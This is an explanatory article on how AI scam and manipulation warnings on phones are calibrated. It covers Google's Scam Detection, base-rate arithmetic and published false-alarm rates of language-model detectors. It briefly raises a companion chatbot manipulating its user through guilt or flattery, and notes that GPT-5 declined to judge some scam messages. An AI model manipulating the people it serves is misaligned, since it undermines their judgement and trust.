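# Calibrating AI assistants that warn users about scams and manipulation

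## What are AI scam and manipulation warnings, and what does it mean to calibrate them?

An AI scam warning is an alert that appears during a call or while a person is reading a message, when software estimates that the caller or sender is probably trying to defraud them. Large phone makers now include these warnings on ordinary phones. Manipulation warnings, which are newer and less settled, alert a user that a person or chatbot is using deception or pressure to steer them. Either kind of warning can appear when nothing is wrong or fail to appear when harm is happening. Calibrating a warning system means bringing its estimates, the point at which it interrupts, and people's trust in it into line with how often it is right.

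Google (2024) introduced Scam Detection, a feature of its phone app, with the example of a caller who claims to work for the user's bank, reports a breach of the account and asks for an urgent transfer. The feature follows the conversation and can respond with a sound, a vibration and a warning on the screen. AARP's *Google Uses AI to Detect Fraud and Scams on Android Phones* described a Google simulation of a similar call, in which an alarm sounds and the screen shows "Likely scam" with a note that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe.

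The script can work even on people who know about it. In Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, published in February 2026, an IT professional in California describes a call that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address and told him about a suspicious charge. He stayed on the line longer than he normally would, until the warning came up. Then he hung up, opened the bank's app and found no fraudulent charge. Google picked this story, so it doesn't show how often the feature works, but it does illustrate the alert's purpose, which is to create a pause in which the person can check with someone other than the caller.

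People told the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, that they lost about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, the highest figure on record and about a quarter more than in 2024. Imposters took $3.5 billion of that, and among those who posed as businesses, the ones posing as banks took the most. Most victims never report, so the true total is higher, perhaps much higher. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, the FTC estimated that fraud in 2024 could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion, compared with just over $12 billion in reported losses.

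### What the phone checks and what it shows

Older defences label or block suspicious numbers before the phone rings, but the labels become less useful because scammers keep changing numbers, as Google explained in its white paper *What comes next in the fight against unwanted phone calls?* (2025). The paper divides a scam call into a hook that provokes fear or curiosity, an impersonation that builds trust, and a final request for personal details or an irreversible payment. The first two stages can sound just like a real call from a bank's fraud department. The giveaway tends to come late, which is why it helps to check the conversation as well as the number.

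For calls, Scam Detection is off until the user turns it on. It runs only on calls that could be scams and never on calls with saved contacts, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, from March 2025. When it runs, the phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes after that, so that the other party knows the feature is on. On a Pixel 9 or later, the conversation is analyzed by Gemini Nano, a Google language model small enough to run on the handset; older Pixels use simpler machine-learning models. The phone keeps no recording or transcript and sends none to Google. If the model rates a scam as highly likely, the phone plays a sound, vibrates and shows a notice. The user can then choose "Not a scam", which dismisses the alert, or "End call", according to Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*.

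Scam Detection in Google Messages is on by default, unlike the version for calls, though it too covers only people outside the user's contacts. Google says the defaults differ because speech on a call is fleeting, whereas messages are already on the device. An illustration in Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025), *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, shows a text from someone claiming to be a friend of the recipient's father and offering a cryptocurrency investment with guaranteed returns. A pale red box under the text labels it a probable scam and links to advice on spotting scams. The option to disagree with the label is a plain link, while the option to report and block the sender is a dark red button, so the design favors reporting and blocking.

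Messages are no longer processed only on the device. In October 2026 Google announced Enhanced protection, an opt-in setting that sends message context to larger Gemini models in the cloud (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). The processing happens inside an encrypted environment that Google says even its own staff cannot look into. A separate feature puts a "likely scam" label on notifications from chat apps, and tapping the label shows tips such as not sharing personal information (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*). This feature began on Pixel phones, and Google is extending it to other Android brands.

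Scam Detection has expanded quickly since its first beta, which covered only English speakers in the United States. At the start of December 2026, the version for calls worked on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets, with Singapore, Indonesia and Poland among the latest, and on some Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan (Sharma, 2026, *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*). The version for messages had reached more than 20 countries by February and was rolling out to India and Japan.

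Samsung's *How to use AI Scam detection on your Galaxy phone* says owners of recent Galaxy phones can choose a tone, a vibration or both for scam alerts. This may not be a separate detector, since Google's *A more intelligent Android on Samsung Galaxy S26* says Google's Scam Detection is built into the Samsung phone app on that model. But Samsung lists the feature as on by default, while Google lists it as off. Samsung also launched an alert for voice phishing (fraud by phone call) in South Korea. Shaik (2025), in *Samsung details how Galaxy phones protect people from voice phishing*, reported that it distinguishes suspected cases from confirmed ones.

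Some related protections involve much less guesswork. Under an arrangement between Google and several banks, Android checks with the bank's app whether the bank really placed the call. If the caller fails the check, the phone hangs up and then alerts the user. This works because the bank knows whether it made the call. Scam Detection has only the words of the conversation, so it can only estimate how likely a scam is.

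### Two different tasks

All of these systems warn users about fraud. This is a fairly simple warning problem because the fraudster is a third party, the user does not want to lose money, and people can usually establish afterwards whether there was fraud, for example by checking whether the bank made the call.

Manipulation warnings are harder to define than scam warnings. Manipulation here means influence that gets around a person's judgement, for example through false urgency, guilt, flattery or a selective account of the facts. It need not involve theft or lying. Similar tactics can also be harmless, as when a shop creates urgency with a sale that really does end on Friday, or a friend uses guilt to get someone to see a doctor. No call log can settle such cases, so two careful people can label the same conversation differently, and a detector's error rate then depends partly on whose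 labels are used. The manipulator may also be someone the user chose and likes, such as a partner or a chatbot the user has talked to every evening for a year. If the chatbot is the manipulator, the company best placed to warn the user also has a product to protect.

The two tasks overlap in long-running scams. In romance baiting, also known as "pig butchering", the scammer slowly builds a relationship before proposing a fraudulent investment. Google has acknowledged that such schemes rely on gradual manipulation and lack the typical warning signs, which is why it brought in a more capable model to look for them on its newest phones. But Scam Detection does not check messages from saved contacts, and someone who has chatted with a new friend for two months may well have saved the number. This exemption presumably spares users many false alarms, but it probably also causes Scam Detection to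 miss some of the costliest frauds. Investment scams accounted for about half of the losses that Americans reported in 2025, at an average of more than $10,000 each.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Any warning system that checks an item and then either warns or stays silent has four possible outcomes.

| | The system warns | The system stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **The item is a scam** | Correct warning | Miss (false negative) |
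| **The item is legitimate** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence |

Two rates summarise the table. Sensitivity is the share of real scams that the system flags (correct warnings divided by correct warnings plus misses). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct silences). A user who receives a warning cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that are correct.

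Most detectors estimate the probability of a scam and warn the user when that score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector screens 100 scam calls and 1,000 legitimate ones. With the threshold at 90%, it flags 40 of the scams and one legitimate call. Its sensitivity is 40%, its false-positive rate is 0.1%, and 40 of its 41 warnings are right. With the threshold lowered to 50%, it might flag 80 scams and 30 legitimate calls. Sensitivity rises to 80%, but the false-positive rate rises to 3%, and more than a quarter of the warnings are wrong. That share would be even higher if scams made up less than one call in eleven. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better model.

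The product's sensitivity also differs from the model's, because the phone first filters which calls reach the model. If that filter lets through 80% of scam calls and the model flags 70% of those, the product catches 56%. When a reporter tested the beta for Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024), the feature switched on for calls from a hidden number but not for calls from an ordinary unsaved number or an internet phone line. Google may well have changed the rule since.

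Companies tend to publish counts of flags, which give none of these rates. For example, Google's tool for spotting callers who impersonate a user's contacts has flagged more than a million suspected fake calls since June 2026, but that total includes both correct warnings and false alarms. False alarms can make people miss important calls. In a 2023 Google survey of 551 American adults, 31% had missed at least one in the previous three months because of a mistaken spam label. Those labels depend partly on reports from other users, who sometimes report a legitimate business just because it annoyed them.

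Three terms describe how people respond to a warning system. Compliance means acting on a warning when one appears, as the man in California did when he hung up. Reliance means assuming all is well when no warning appears. Someone who turns on Scam Detection, hears no alert during a call and concludes the caller must be genuine is relying on it. An override means dismissing an alert and going on as before. Tapping "Not a scam" is the right response to a false alarm, but a victim who already trusted the caller would do the same.

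### Three senses of "calibrated"

Statisticians call a detector calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the calls it scores at 30%, for example, about 30 in 100 turn out to be scams, and the same holds at other scores. Good weather forecasts have this property. Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful, since one that gave every call the same score, equal to the overall share of scams, would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell scams from legitimate calls. Calibration still matters for the wording of an alert. "Likely scam" is a rough statement of probability, and it would be false if only one such alert in ten were right.

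A second sense of calibration concerns the threshold for warning. A detector with accurate probabilities can still interrupt too often or too seldom. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which cannot be determined from data about calls. Google gave its view in 2024, after Android Authority tested its call alerts. The reporter's colleague posed as a Chase Bank employee, a prize caller who wanted $200 in gift cards, and someone urging a wire transfer to a foreign bank. No alert appeared, even when the reporter read out a real Social Security number. Google then supplied a script that it was sure would work, which set off the alert on one of two attempts. Google explained, in the reporter's paraphrase, that it would much rather alert users when it had little doubt than alert them so often that they began to ignore the warnings.

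The reporter found this sensible, and added that the colleague had not been a realistic enough scammer. These are separate explanations for the detector's silence. If the threshold is above 70%, a real scam that scored 70% could pass without a warning. An unrealistic scammer, however, gives the detector little to detect, and since a staged call between colleagues is not a scam, silence was arguably correct. A handful of role-played calls to a beta can't show which explanation is right, and the reporter had promised not to reveal how the system works, for fear of helping scammers. Google's preference does mean missing some scams. Because a missed scam can empty an account while a false alarm may waste only a few seconds, there is also a case for warning sooner and more gently. Samsung's split between suspected and confirmed cases amounts to having two thresholds.

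The third sense concerns the user, whose trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Compliance and reliance have to match separately. With a detector tuned the way Google described, a sensible user would take every alert very seriously and take almost no reassurance from silence. For the invented detector at its 90% threshold, an alert multiplies the odds that a call is a scam by 400, because it flags 40% of scams and 0.1% of legitimate calls. Silence cuts those odds by only about two-fifths.

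Google gives users mixed messages about how much to rely on its scam warnings. Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, credit Android with the highest level of built-in scam protection. On its help page for Scam Detection, however, Google cautions that the feature cannot catch every scam call and asks people to stay careful with unknown numbers. Someone who has read only the first statement has some reason to assume that a call without a warning is safe.

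## If a detector is 99% accurate, how many of its warnings are false?

The share of false warnings depends mostly on how rare scams are among the calls the detector checks. If one call in a thousand is a scam, a detector with very good test results can give about eleven false alarms for every correct warning. If one call in twenty is a scam, more than four out of five of the same detector's warnings are correct.

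The phrase "99% accurate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the detector judges 99% of all calls correctly, but when one call in a thousand is a scam, a detector that never warns anyone is 99.9% accurate by that measure. A more useful reading is that the detector stays silent on 99% of legitimate calls, a false-positive rate of 1%. Its sensitivity is a separate number, say 90%.

### Counting the warnings

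If 100 of 100,000 calls are scams, a detector that flags 90% of scams and 1% of legitimate calls will flag 90 scams and 999 legitimate calls. About 92% of its 1,089 warnings are therefore false, which makes its positive predictive value about 8%. Most of the warnings are false because there are 999 legitimate calls for every scam.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result for any set of rates. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then

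positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The top of the fraction is the share of all calls that are scams and trigger a warning. The bottom adds the share that are legitimate and trigger one anyway. The formula is easier to use with odds. A warning multiplies the odds that a call is a scam by *s*/*f*. Here that ratio is 90, so the odds rise from 1:999 to 90:999, or roughly 1:11.

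With sensitivity fixed at 90%, the share of warnings that are correct comes out as follows.

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold raises the share of warnings that are correct about as much as making scams ten times more common would. Raising sensitivity helps much less. Even a detector that caught every scam would be right in only 9% of its warnings at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%.

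Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, used the same figures to argue that deepfake detectors need a different kind of test. Their 90% is a stricter measure than sensitivity because it counts only attacks that the defence stopped before the victim complied, and a victim can ignore a correct warning. They also point out that the usual summary score for detectors, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), doesn't change with the base rate. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen scam above a randomly chosen legitimate call, which doesn't depend on how many of each there are. Whether 8% is good enough depends on the harm done by false alarms and missed scams. They note that a callback before a large transfer may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

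### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic account of this problem in computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how common the condition is. The paper introduces it with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

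Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection systems, which scan a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day, and two attacks a day that each leave traces in ten records. Counting every ten records as one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are attacks. If the system catches every attack and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events, there is about one false alarm a day and two real ones, so 66% of alarms are correct. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are correct. Sensitivity has a smaller effect. At the lower false-positive rate, reducing it from 100% to 70% lowers the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%.

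Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks. Several of the detectors with published test results had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imagined site, though a few came close to the target. Axelsson acknowledged that the number of attacks a day was a guess. A different guess would change the target but not the reasoning.

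A warning is more likely to be correct on a phone, where the base rate might be one scam in a thousand calls rather than one event in 50,000. That rate may also change. Axelsson expected it to fall on computer networks, because log data would grow faster than attacks. Google expects scam calls to become more common as AI makes them cheaper. If that happens, a larger share of warnings will be correct even if the detector does not improve.

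Axelsson also calculated how often the absence of a warning is correct. In the example of 100,000 calls, 98,911 draw no warning and only 10 of those are scams, so a call without a warning is legitimate about 99.99% of the time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 99.9% of all the calls were legitimate.

### Why systems skip contacts and check in stages

A developer who can't lower the false-positive rate any further can raise the base rate by skipping calls that are unlikely to be scams. Suppose 98,000 of the 100,000 calls come from saved contacts and all 100 scams come from strangers. If the detector checks only the other 2,000 calls, the base rate becomes 1 in 20. With the same error rates, the detector still flags 90 scams but only 19 legitimate calls, so about 83% of its warnings are correct. Google's Scam Detection, as described earlier, never runs on calls with saved contacts,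 and The Asia Business Daily reported in February 2026 that Samsung's voice-phishing alert also analyzes only calls from unknown numbers.

The real gain is probably smaller, for two reasons. First, skipping contacts rarely raises the base rate fiftyfold. Hiya (2023), a company that screens calls for phone carriers, classed 10% of all the calls it handled in 2022 as spam or fraud. Hiya's *State of the Call 2024* (2024) put the figure for calls from unknown numbers in 2023 at 28%. The two figures cover different years and different sets of calls, but they suggest a factor of about three. Tripling a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise the share of correct warnings from 8% to about 21%.

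The other reason is that false alarms aren't spread evenly across calls. A chat with a sister about dinner is unlikely to set off a scam detector, so exempting it removes a call but hardly any false alarms. The remaining calls include the legitimate ones that sound most like scams, such as a clinic asking for a date of birth or a company chasing an unpaid bill. The detector's false-positive rate on the remaining calls will therefore be higher than its rate on all calls, but the 83% figure assumes it stays at 1%. Exempting contacts still helps with privacy and battery life, but how much it improves the warnings depends on how many of the false alarms came from contacts.

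Staged checking works on the same principle. A simple first check, perhaps on the number and the calling pattern, might pass on 90% of scams and 5% of legitimate calls. Of the original 100,000 calls, 90 scams and 4,995 legitimate calls would then reach the second stage, where almost 1 in 55 calls is a scam. If the second stage is the detector from before, it flags 81 scams and about 50 legitimate calls, so 62% of the warnings are correct. The two stages together miss nine more scams than the detector alone.

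This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the legitimate calls that the first stage wrongly flags also tend to confuse the second, so that it flags 5% of them instead of 1%, only about a quarter of the warnings are correct. So it helps if the stages look at different evidence. According to GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), the South Korean carrier LG Uplus uses several models on the handset, including a small language model that judges whether a conversation is voice phishing, and its system also looks for synthetic voices. A debt collector who talks like a scammer will usually have a human voice, although many scammers do too.

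Another way to raise the base rate is to check the conversation only at high-value decision points, such as a request for a transfer, as Ho and colleagues suggest. Scams are more common at these points because most scams have to reach one and most legitimate calls never do. The drawback is that a warning may come too late if it arrives as the victim presses "send".

### From a rate to a number of interruptions

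A percentage gives people little sense of how often false alarms will interrupt them. Someone who has ten conversations checked a day has 3,650 checked a year. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they would get about 36 false alarms a year, or one every ten days. If one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, they would also get three or four correct warnings a year. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would get three or four false alarms a year, and at 0.01%, about one every three years.

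The number of false alarms barely depends on the base rate. A person whom scammers never target gets the same 36 false alarms as someone who meets three or four scams a year, but no correct warnings. False alarms from separate detectors also add up, so the total on a phone that checks calls, texts and chat notifications can be high even if each detector produces few.

For a company with a million such users, a false-positive rate of 0.01% means 1,000 false alarms a day, enough to fill a support queue, even though each user would see one only every few years.

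### How common are scams really?

The formula uses the share of checked conversations that are fraudulent, but most published figures measure something else. Hiya's *Global Call Threat Report Q1 2025* (2025) classified unknown calls worldwide in late 2024 as 9% fraud, 22% nuisance and 69% other. Nuisance calls, such as persistent but legal telemarketing, are often counted with fraud. A scam detector that warns about a legal sales call has raised a false alarm, so the relevant base rate is 9%, not the combined 31%.

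The figures also vary by country and over time. In 2025 spam and fraud made up 79% of unknown calls in Indonesia, according to *The Machine Era of Spam Calls* (2026) by Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app. In Chile the share rose from 51% to 70% in six months. In Britain, Hiya's *The United Kingdom Leads all of Europe in Phone Fraud* (2023) put spam at 28% of unknown calls in late 2022 and classed nearly half of that as fraud. Even among traffic that passes the US system for authenticating where a call comes from, TNS (2026), which analyzes call traffic for carriers, tags 10–12% as unwanted.

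All of these companies sell call protection, and their figures come from their own classifiers, so false alarms inflate them. The detector in the first example flags 1.09% of calls when only 0.1% are scams, so counting its flags as scams would overstate the problem elevenfold. The standard correction is to subtract the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divide by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which requires knowing both rates. False alarms inflate the figures less where spam is common, but definitions can still change the result a lot. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) reported that telemarketing and scams fell by 13 percentage points in a month, to 47% of automated calls. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, attributed the drop to its own new classification method, which gives less weight to the use of thousands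 of different numbers because legitimate callers now do this too.

A detector that listens to conversations can check only the calls people answer. In Google's surveys, 60% of Americans said they typically reject or ignore calls from unknown numbers, and 42% said they had answered a call and spoken to a scammer in the past year. On Pixel phones, people answer calls labelled as spam 34% less often. So fraud probably makes up a smaller share of conversations than of incoming calls, and 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for someone who mostly talks to people they know. The rate could be many times higher for a person who answers every call and whose number is on scammers' lists, and the same detector's warnings would then be right far more often.

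These figures are for phone calls and can't be applied to texts or chat apps, where sending is cheaper and the mix of senders is different. The base rate of manipulation by a chatbot or a partner depends on how manipulation is defined, so a precise figure would mean little.

Surveys that ask people how many scam calls they get are even weaker evidence than the companies' classifiers. In a Google survey of 1,961 American adults in late 2024, 40% reported several scam calls a day, 37% several spam calls a day, and 40% several calls a day from unknown numbers. If these answers were accurate, nearly everyone who got several unknown calls a day would also be getting several scam calls, and very few of the unknown calls could be from couriers or clinics. The answers seem to measure suspicion, since most respondents don't pick up and 83% said they expect an unknown caller to be a scammer or a telemarketer.

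The totals don't match either. If the 53% who report at least one scam call a day and the 40% who report several are right, the average is at least 28 a month per adult. YouMail estimated 1.92 billion telemarketing and scam robocalls in May 2026, or about seven per American adult. The dates differ, and the robocall estimate excludes scammers who dial by hand, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

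It is even harder to survey people about the technology behind a call. One in four Americans has received an AI deepfake voice call, according to Hiya's *State of the Call 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 12,000 people in six countries. People would not notice a good deepfake and might mistake an odd-sounding real caller for a fake, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Why results on a balanced test set mislead

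Researchers often test detectors on sets in which about half the items are scams, since this gives them enough examples of each kind. On such a set, 98.9% of the warnings from the detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 items were scams, 8% of its warnings would be correct.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a test from outside security, in which one detector was run on three pools of data tied to US economic announcements. In the first pool every item was a true case, so false alarms were impossible and precision was 100%. In the second, 82% were true cases and precision was 91%. In the third, only 10.5% were true cases and precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% predicted by Bayes' rule but far below the roughly 95% someone would expect from averaging the first two pools. The detector had a very high false-positive rate of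 36%, but this hardly showed in the first two pools because they had so few negative items.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check whether the references in academic papers are real, found that at a base rate of 2%, only 4% of the flags raised by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, were correct. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate don't depend on the base rate, so ranking tools by their share of correct flags gives the same order at any base rate. A ranking by accuracy on a balanced set may not hold at other base rates. For example, a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate has 96% accuracy on a balanced set, while one with 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate has 90%. But if 1 call in 1,000 is a scam, 3% of the first detector's warnings are correct, compared with 44% of the second's.

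Balanced test sets also tend to contain too few legitimate items to measure a low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of 500 legitimate calls, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, if the detector catches 90% of scams and 1 in 1,000 calls is a scam, only 13% of its warnings would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 legitimate calls without a false alarm.

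Figures from real use avoid the artificial mix, but companies don't always say what their percentages are based on. KT, a South Korean carrier, reported 90.3% accuracy after two months of its in-call detector, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*. KT had analyzed 1,528 calls that drew a "Caution" or "Danger" alert. It confirmed about a quarter as scams, either through a police blacklist or because the callers impersonated police or prosecutors. It is unclear how KT judged the rest. Some false alarms came from calls about billing and payment collection, which a system would still check even if it skipped calls from contacts.

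The Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition* later gave a figure of 91.6% for the first half of 2025, when KT analyzed 14.6 million calls. If that were the accuracy over all those calls, KT would have made about 1.2 million mistakes, so the figure probably covers a much smaller set, perhaps the calls that triggered a warning. In that case, it would be a positive predictive value, and quite a good one. But Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* noted that KT's earlier announcement did not include a figure for how often it flagged legitimate calls.

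## How often do AI systems flag legitimate calls and messages?

In tests published in 2026, some AI systems flagged none of the legitimate conversations they checked and others flagged more than half. The better systems mostly flagged between 0.3% and 7%. If one conversation in a thousand is a scam, even a 0.3% rate would make most warnings false.

Phone makers and carriers rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the evidence comes mainly from researchers who tested language models and prototypes, usually on text. These tests show that the rate depends on the model, its instructions, and the kind of legitimate conversation tested, but they don't give the error rate of Google's or Samsung's detector.

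### Everyday chat is too easy a test

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that uses several language-model prompts to identify scams that unfold over a long chat. One prompt looks for links, phone numbers and email addresses in each incoming message, and others check whether these belong to the company the sender claims to represent. After the third message, another prompt summarises the conversation and rates the threat. It updates the summary every five messages, or every two if the threat is high, so the system does not have to reread the whole chat. A last prompt writes advice for the user. The system ran on DeepSeek V3.1, a 2025 model that newer models now outperform.

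The researchers fixed the prompts and thresholds and then tested the system on 278 conversations. It flagged 126 of the 128 scams and 4 of the 150 legitimate conversations, a sensitivity of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 2.7%.

The 2.7% false-alarm rate is flattering because the test included few legitimate conversations that resemble scams. Of the 150 legitimate conversations, 135 came from public collections of ordinary dialogue, which rarely sounds like fraud. The researchers wrote the other 15 to resemble scams, such as a real fraud alert from a bank, or a colleague's gift-card request that turns out to be genuine. All four false alarms were wrong-number conversations, which the researchers' error analysis describes as legitimate conversations deliberately shaped like scams, so they seem to belong to the 15. If so, the detector flagged about a quarter of the lookalikes and none of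 the ordinary conversations.

The researchers then wrote another 76 legitimate conversations that opened the way a scam might. The detector flagged five of them, or 6.6%. These were two of the ten wrong-number conversations, one about a relative who needed money, one about cryptocurrency and one about gift cards. It flagged none of the 38 that involved recruiters, bank alerts, online marketplaces or customer support.

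With only 76 conversations, the true false-alarm rate for this kind of material could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 14.5%. Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for real use because they deliberately made the conversations hard. That seems optimistic, since their own margin of error extends to more than twice that figure. The conversations also contain no links, phone numbers or email addresses, which real messages from couriers and clinics often include. The researchers acknowledge that a firm figure requires real legitimate conversations from the channels that scammers use.

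Experiments with simpler versions of the system show how missed scams trade off against false alarms. Without the step that checks the sender's contact details, the system caught the same number of scams but raised ten false alarms instead of four. A version that read only the last six messages raised no false alarms but missed 39% of the scams. Two other versions gave the model the whole conversation in a single prompt. One flagged two legitimate conversations and the other ten, so a fairly small change in the set-up can matter as much as a large change in the design.

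It is also unclear how the detector would behave in a friendship that lasts for years. It checks a chat repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm. It flagged none of the 36 legitimate conversations with 15 or more messages, but the longest had only 32.

#### People without help, and people with the detector

People also raise many false alarms without a detector. In the first of two user studies, Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations each. The participants recognised 73.5% of the scams but judged only 49.5% of the legitimate conversations to be safe. For the rest, they suspected a scam or answered "not sure". The people and the detector judged different sets of conversations, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, a detector that flags 7% of difficult legitimate messages might reduce false alarms overall for someone who already suspects half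 of their legitimate messages, provided they trust the messages it doesn't flag.

In the second study, 45 other people each used the detector on 12 conversations. Their average trust in AI safety advice rose from 3.89 to 4.60 out of 5 during the session, but the study had no comparison group. No participant's rating fell on any of the four questions. The researchers found this suspicious and suggested that people may have given the answers they thought were wanted.

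Participants' stated intentions are more informative. They chose a safe action after 87% of the 270 scam warnings. They rejected 33 of the warnings, and in seven of those cases they continued the conversation until the warnings grew more obvious. In 69% of the cases where participants correctly identified a scam, the detector had caught it first. But the researchers grouped responses by whether participants agreed with the warning, not by whether the warning was right, so the study doesn't show how well people spot false alarms.

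### General-purpose models and models trained on fraud

Most people who want a second opinion on a message will probably paste it into a chatbot. Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, imitated this with a one-line prompt that asked whether a text looked like a scam. The scam messages came from 175,430 exchanges that Reddit users posted as screenshots between 2020 and 2025, and the legitimate texts came from a public collection of human chat.

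Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, did best, flagging 0.5% of the legitimate texts and missing 6.9% of the scams. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, also raised few false alarms, but it missed 18.8% of the scams and declined to judge nearly 4% of them. Mistral Fraud, which developers had trained on artificial fraud transcripts specifically to detect fraud, had the worst false-positive rate, flagging 60.2% of the legitimate texts.

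These legitimate texts were ordinary chat, so the 0.5%, like the 2.7%, probably understates false alarms. The 60.2% looks even worse because the model was flagging conversations that were nothing like a bank alert or a delivery notice.

Models trained on fraud can still raise few false alarms. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, used records of real voice-phishing conversations from the Korean National Police Agency and matched them with legitimate conversations from financial consultations, everyday dialogue and simulated calls from police officers to citizens. They added the police calls to reduce false alarms. Of 1,426 legitimate conversations, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 351 (25%) and OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged 38 (2.7%). Both are older models. Two much smaller models that the researchers had trained on their own data flagged four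 each (0.3%).

Gemini's overall accuracy in this test was 87%. Since about half of the conversations were scams, nearly all of its mistakes must have been false alarms, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

The small models trained on the same kinds of conversation that they later judged, which makes the test easier than real use. The two successful models have nearly 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. With the same training, a model with 8 billion parameters reached only 86% accuracy, and one with 1 billion reached only 63%. This is a concern for detectors that run on phones, because they have to be small, although phone makers may have better training data and methods.

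Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, found that training a model on one collection of samples may not carry over to new material. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on part of their collection. It correctly labelled 59% of the held-out samples, but 39% of 59,991 samples from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training, correctly labelled about 60% of both sets.

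#### Harder messages and better instructions

These percentages are low partly because the samples are hard. Many came from Reddit users asking whether something was a scam, and others were screenshots from image searches and paid volunteers. Annotators labeled each of the 2,742 samples as scam, clean or uncertain, and chose "uncertain" for 802 because even an expert could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address.

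The nine models in the test, all from 2023 or 2024, were poor at recognising clean messages. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o1 did best, labelling 58% of them clean, while Llama 3 8B labelled only 1.9% of them clean. Llama 3 8B caught 98.5% of the scams, but it also labelled about 96% of all samples as scams, so its high sensitivity is misleading on its own.

Better instructions helped some models a lot. When the researchers added a list of twelve common scam signs, such as urgency and unusual forms of payment, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42% of the clean messages, up from 2.6%, while its sensitivity fell only from 96% to 92%. But o1 recognised slightly fewer clean messages with the list than without it.

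Another remedy is to give the model examples to compare with. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, had ChatGPT-4 look up similar confirmed scams before judging a message. The false-positive rate fell from 17.2% to 3.5%, and the share of missed scams fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. They call the experiment preliminary, and the scam messages in it were artificial, so the examples may have resembled the test messages more closely than they would in real use. They say that adding new scams to the collection updates the detector without retraining it. Detectors need some kind of updating because their error rates change as scammers change their methods.

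A filter can also raise few false alarms because it isn't looking for signs of a scam. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran romance-baiting conversations through three general safety filters from Meta, Google and OpenAI, which flagged none of them. These filters look for content such as hate speech and threats, but most messages in the trust-building stage of a romance scam are friendly. Lu and colleagues found that the models they tested struggled with scams that start as casual conversation but did much better on fake parcel and road-toll notices, which follow a few set templates.

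### Warning for the wrong reason

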